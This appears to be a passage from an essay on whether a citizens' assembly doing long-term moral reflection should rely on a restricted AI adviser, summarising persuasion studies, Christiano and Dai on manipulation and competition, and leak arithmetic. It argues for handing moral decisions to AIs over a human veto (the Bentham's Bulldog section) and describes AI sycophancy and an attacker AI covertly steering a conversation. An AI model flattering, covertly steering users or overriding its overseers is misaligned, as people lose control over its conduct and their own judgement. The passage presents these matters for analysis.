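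Axios reported in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* that OpenAI had announced prohibitions similar to Anthropic's. Few customers could have judged which contract was stricter. But they could see that Anthropic had given up a large customer, which a company would be unlikely to do if it didn't mean what it said. The operator of a restricted adviser might earn trust the same way, by publicly turning down a client who wanted verdicts.

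ChatGPT was back in first place on the App Store before the end of March, with Claude second, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal controversy*. The ranking reflects new downloads, so it doesn't show whether the people who had switched stayed with Claude. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also about 60 times as large as Claude's, so the 10% worldwide rise in Claude's daily users on 2 March equalled less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's daily users. Claude was already rising in the rankings, having entered the top ten on 13 February after a Super Bowl advertising campaign about OpenAI's plan to put adverts in ChatGPT.

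The people who switched gave up very little. Anthropic's limits applied to the military, so Claude answered their questions as fully as it had before the dispute. Their main loss was what their old chatbot had stored about them, and Anthropic had just released a feature for importing it. They could support a restriction whose burden fell on the Pentagon and Anthropic, but someone who chose a restricted moral adviser would bear the burden herself whenever she wanted its opinion.

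## Does evidence from other kinds of advice carry over to moral reflection?

The people who moved to Claude were choosing a general assistant rather than a moral adviser. Most of the other cases are no closer to moral reflection. Doctors wanted a treatment plan, programmers wanted working code and members of Congress wanted a cost estimate for a bill. An assembly deciding how much a death 500 years from now should count differs from them in at least four ways, only one of which clearly helps a restricted adviser.

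### Feedback, delay, numbers and permanence

No later event will show the members that they took bad advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much such feedback matters. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the early conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. Among participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that had been right later persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had been wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which the researchers treat as no real difference.

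There is no such feedback on moral questions, so a restricted adviser can't win users back by being proved right, and nobody can prove that its users reached worse conclusions.

Moral reflection differs from other kinds of advice most in the restricted adviser's favour in how much delay it can tolerate. Toby Ord, commenting on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), wrote that the long reflection should ideally take thousands of years, and that humanity could wait for up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its future. Paul Christiano has guessed that delaying the settlement of space by a year loses about a billionth of the future's value. At that rate, even MacAskill's 10,000 years would lose only one part in 100,000, so speed, one of the unrestricted adviser's main selling points, would give it almost no advantage. Ord also wants humanity to put off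 building superintelligence in the meantime and rely on narrower tools, such as Wikipedia and theorem provers, which would keep the most persuasive rivals out of the competition. But a real assembly has a closing date, and a longer reflection gives even a slight preference for unrestricted advice more time to build up.

With only a hundred members, the assembly would be easy to supervise, as a jury is. But its members would be deciding for everyone alive and everyone born later, so a faction or a government would have far more reason to try to influence each of them than a drug company has to influence one doctor.

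A mistake may also be permanent. A patient can change doctors and a legislature can repeal a law, but nobody can recall a fleet of ships that has left to settle other stars. This makes it more important to protect the members' judgement, but also worse to withhold an argument that would have rightly changed their minds. It gives no individual member a new reason to leave her phone at home.

### Bare verdicts and good reasons

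A rule against arguments makes most sense if arguments persuade people. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments which suggest that they often don't. The experiments used everyday dilemmas, such as one in which a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online.

In the first experiment, 189 people read the same AI-written advice, attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the advice swayed them equally under both names. In the second, 490 people tried out a chatbot before it advised them on a dilemma. Half of them tried a version that gave useless answers, such as telling a participant with idle teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. People rated this version far lower, but when it gave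 a sensible-looking recommendation on the dilemma, they moved as far towards it as people who had used the good version.

The third experiment varied the reasons given for the advice. The chatbot advised 663 people to take the selfish option, such as selling to the stranger. Some people got good reasons, some got only the recommendation, padded with a restatement of the dilemma, and others got absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale, and good reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found much the same in 2026 with a single life-or-death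 dilemma.

This strengthens the worry about an adviser limited to "yes" or "no", since the verdict alone apparently influences people. A rule against giving verdicts looks better on this evidence than a rule about the length of answers.

The effects were small, though, and people read a few sentences instead of having a discussion. Jones and colleagues found that conversations persuaded people much more than a one-line hint, and that flattery was the tactic most associated with success. Perhaps long exchanges persuade more because of the back-and-forth itself and not because they offer better reasons, but no experiment has yet separated the two for moral questions. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports substantial changes in moral judgement after people read a model's objections, but the study had no comparison group that read a person's objections.

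How long such changes last matters for the assembly, because members can still consult a chatbot at home. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from rules that nobody may break, and the other from whatever produces the most well-being overall. Each version moved people towards its kind of reasoning, and the shift was still present two weeks later, although it had partly faded for the rule-based version. The follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered their answers. If the lasting effect is real, a conversation with such a model could still influence a member's vote two weeks later.

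### Advisers that fit their reasons to the user

Those experiments fixed the adviser's position in advance, but the chatbot on a member's phone may adjust its position to hers. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 simulated conversations in which four leading models advised on 200 dilemmas. The researchers changed details that should make no moral difference, such as which view the user said she held, and checked whether the advice changed.

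When a user stated a view, three of the models shifted their final advice towards it, by 2% to 6.5% on average. Claude showed no significant shift. The three that shifted also changed their justifications, sometimes with language that seemed designed to let the user act with a clear conscience. Tennant and colleagues call this "moral deliberative sycophancy". It is harder to notice than ordinary flattery, because a member who gets a well-argued case for her own view has little reason to suspect that her colleague got an equally good one for the opposite view.

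The order in which the user raised considerations had a larger effect. Reversing the order flipped the models' recommendation for or against an action in 13% to 22% of cases, and the models tended to favour whichever consideration came last. A member who mentions her grandchildren at the end of her question might therefore get a different verdict from one who mentions them at the start. The simulated users followed a script of at most five turns, so the size of these effects in a long, real conversation is unknown.

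An adviser that adapts its advice to its user may not change her decision much. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) offered people a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the choice itself, it gave away the whole £97 in all 20 attempts. When it suggested a sum in conversation, the average was about £37, almost exactly what human advisers suggested. People rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the humans, but average donations did not differ significantly: £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

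So advice that people find convincing does not always change what they do with their own money. This is somewhat reassuring, but an assembly member gives up nothing personally by voting, which makes a vote more like the judgements in the Kent experiments than like a donation. The model also had no instructions to persuade anyone, unlike one that a faction uses to persuade its opponents.

### Pausing competition or decoupling it

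Advisers are more of a worry because competition influences what people come to value. Christiano separates deliberation, in which people learn, talk and work out what they want, from competition, in which they make money, run campaigns and fight wars. Competition favours whatever wins, including ideologies that spread well and whichever AI is available first. He fears that competition will speed up as AI takes it over, and leave people with values they would not have chosen.

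One remedy is to pause competition until people have finished deliberating. This would mean stopping wars and any economic development that might later give someone an advantage, and Christiano thinks such a pause is too uncertain and distant to rely on. His alternative is to separate deliberation from competition. Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals. Each has an AI that earns money, fights if necessary and keeps its owner safe, while Alice and Bob take as long as they like to decide what they want. Each later tells the AI how to use whatever it has gained. If the AIs are capable and do what their owners intend, Alice's conclusions don't have to depend on who was winning while she thought.

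Decoupling would answer most of the strategic argument against restricted advisers, because a government whose AIs already protected its position would risk little by letting its assembly deliberate slowly using bare figures.

Persuasion fits neither category. Alice has to talk to Bob to learn from him and settle their disagreements, but the same conversation lets him mislead her. Each also has a motive to become cleverer quickly in order to manipulate the other, so the race resumes while they deliberate. Christiano admits he has no clean answer, but suggests that groups might deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, or agree early on not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation. Separate groups can't learn much from each other, however, and one may return hostile. An agreement requires a definition of manipulation, and Dai complained that almost nobody was working on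 one. An output restriction is a crude substitute for that definition, since it bans a recognisable form of speech in the hope of preventing manipulation, which nobody can define.

In another exchange, Christiano and Dai discussed whether an AI could catch the manipulation instead. Dai imagined an attacker whose AI holds a seemingly normal conversation about philosophy but chooses every remark to lead towards one conclusion. Christiano thought that recognising such remarks takes about as much skill as composing them, so a defender with an equally good AI would notice that the remarks kept pushing the same way. Dai replied that neither a person nor her AI can detect a mistake in philosophy without knowing which kinds of philosophical reasoning to trust. He also worried that if people's AIs treated every unexpected change of mind as a sign of manipulation, moral progress would depend on what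 those AIs let through. The same problem would arise if Scientist AI screened the members' phones.

### Whether competition keeps deliberation honest

Dai also questioned whether deliberation goes better without competition. In his account, today's standards of reasoning came out of the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies that adopted them won wars or grew rich. He suspects that without that pressure, standards might drift like fashions in clothing. Christiano partly agrees. He calls competition an important check on people's sanity, citing a community whose habits of thought are so bad that it reaches insane conclusions about how to use its wealth. Such a community would now lose ground to others with more accurate views, but under perfect decoupling it would keep its share forever.

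They differ mainly over how much of the future's potential value people will lose through bad deliberation. Dai put it at well over 50%. Christiano guessed about 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from "hard" ones. He thought that competitive pressure might halve the easy losses but do little about the hard ones. On his figures, competition would therefore save perhaps 5% of the future's potential value, while on Dai's it could save a good deal more. Neither had much evidence. Christiano saw little sign that societies get permanently stuck in bad thinking, and Dai conceded that he could point only to backsliding happening now.

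Much depends on the kind of competition a restricted adviser faces. Competition between states tests whether their beliefs about steel or vaccines are true, while competition between chatbots tests only whether users come back. Protecting the assembly from competition between chatbots therefore loses little, though protecting its members from people who disagree with them would lose far more.

Christiano said he was most inclined to restrict certain binding commitments that AI might make possible, such as an arrangement that permanently fixes someone's present values. Such a limit applies to actions rather than advice. It would also be easier to enforce than a limit on advice, because a binding commitment has to exist somewhere, whereas a conversation can disappear.

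Dai's more recent essay, *The Long (Self-)Correction*, is gloomier. It argues that people are bad at philosophy, don't realise it and are easily swayed by plausible arguments, so giving them more time to think is not enough. It lists tool AI and Scientist AI among the partial solutions that people propose too optimistically. Dai fears that humanity could go permanently wrong even with every outside danger under control, and people can talk themselves into bad ideas without a machine's help. Ord agreed with much of this but was more hopeful. He replied that humanity has made moral progress for three thousand years, often with only a handful of people free to think about such things, and that he expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to see them coming. If Ord is right, a restriction needs only to prevent sudden capture, but on Dai's view even an adviser that steered nobody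 would leave most of the danger in place.

### Advisers that decide, and advisers that speak up

All of this assumes that people should reach the conclusion themselves. Bentham's Bulldog disputes that, partly because people tend to ignore moral advice they dislike, and predicts that most would ignore a superintelligent adviser that told them the suffering of wild animals mattered enormously. The errors that remain after people consult an AI will be the ones they are least willing to correct. Giving humans a veto over a wiser machine would then be like letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen at chess.

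Under the proposal, people should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, are better than the best human philosophers, hold stable preferences but change them for good reasons, and have successfully run something smaller, such as a company. An early transfer of power should be reversible. Governments could also require leading models from several companies to agree on a plan before acting on it. People might keep control of the solar system while the AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

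The main difficulty with the chess comparison is that moral reflection has no agreed measure of skill, whereas everyone accepts that Carlsen is better at chess because he wins. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing tests of philosophical skill, but philosophers disagree about the questions at issue, and the Kent experiments suggest that an answer can persuade people without their weighing the reasons. Agreement between models from different companies is less reassuring because the companies trained them on much the same writing. The evidence that people ignore unwelcome advice is also mixed. The Kent participants shifted their judgements, while those who discussed a real donation mostly kept to their plans.

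Less radically, Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) argues that advisers should say more than they do now, but openly. In one example, a senator's aide asks which two or three of about a dozen health bills to prioritise. The senator wants bills that will pass and be popular with constituents. The ideal adviser answers the question, then flags "separately" that a bill on pandemic preparedness fits neither aim but could matter enormously, and returns to the aide's question. If the user disagrees, the adviser states its view once, gives a reason and helps anyway, unless the request is harmful.

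The note is tentative, and its author spent only a couple of days on it, but it identifies something that a rule of facts without verdicts would lose. Forethought wants an adviser to question how people are making an important decision, for example by asking whether they should be deciding so quickly or with so few people. An official adviser that could only answer requests for figures would say nothing as the assembly rushed to a vote. The assembly could allow such remarks about procedure without allowing verdicts, since an adviser can say "you have not heard from anyone who opposes this" without saying who is right.

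Openness makes an adviser's influence easier to see but not necessarily weaker. A member who knows that her adviser favours giving full weight to future deaths may still defer to it. Forethought's adviser would also give her a recommendation if she asked for one and had explained enough, so it would be an unrestricted adviser, though a more honest one.

### What one leak would do

Suppose the assembly keeps its restricted adviser and forbids private AI advice, and each member independently has a 2% chance of breaking the rule before the vote. The chance that none of the 100 does is

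0.98^100 ≈ 0.13,

or about 13%. On average, two will. To have a 90% chance of no leak at all, the assembly would have to cut each member's chance to about 0.1%, which is hard to imagine when members go home in the evening.

Members probably don't decide independently, because someone who hears that a colleague has an AI writing her speeches will want one too. In the extreme case, there is a 98% chance that nobody breaks the rule and a 2% chance that everybody does. The average number of members who break it is still two, but a leak would leave nobody relying on the official adviser alone.

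Two leaks matter little if those members can only vote. Suppose a chatbot turns both their votes the same way, a motion needs 51 votes, and each of the other 98 members is equally likely to vote for or against it. The two then change the result about 16% of the time, or about 3% if each of the others has a 60% chance of voting for the motion. But under a unanimity rule, one member whom a chatbot has talked into objecting can block any motion.

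Leaks matter more when members can speak. If one of the two uses her phone to write a speech and persuades one colleague in 20, she has moved about five votes. A place on the six-member drafting committee would give her even more influence, because she could decide which options the others vote on. There is about an 11% chance that at least one of the six has broken the rule.

Open argument can also repair the damage. If a member repeats a chatbot's bad argument, the other 99 have a chance to point out what is wrong with it. This works best if she says where the argument came from, so that colleagues who use the same model don't mistake hearing it again for independent agreement. It works badly for influence that she never states as an argument, such as a flattering conversation that leaves her more certain than before.

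Voting reduces the effect of errors only if they point in different directions. If the answers on members' phones mostly match what they already believe, leaks on the two sides will partly cancel out in the count, though the members may become more stubborn. If every phone runs a model whose answers lean towards counting future deaths in full, each leak adds to the same side. Holding several assemblies doesn't remove this problem. With five under the same conditions, there is about a 51% chance that at least one has no leak, but nobody would know which, and all five might agree because their members had consulted the same model.
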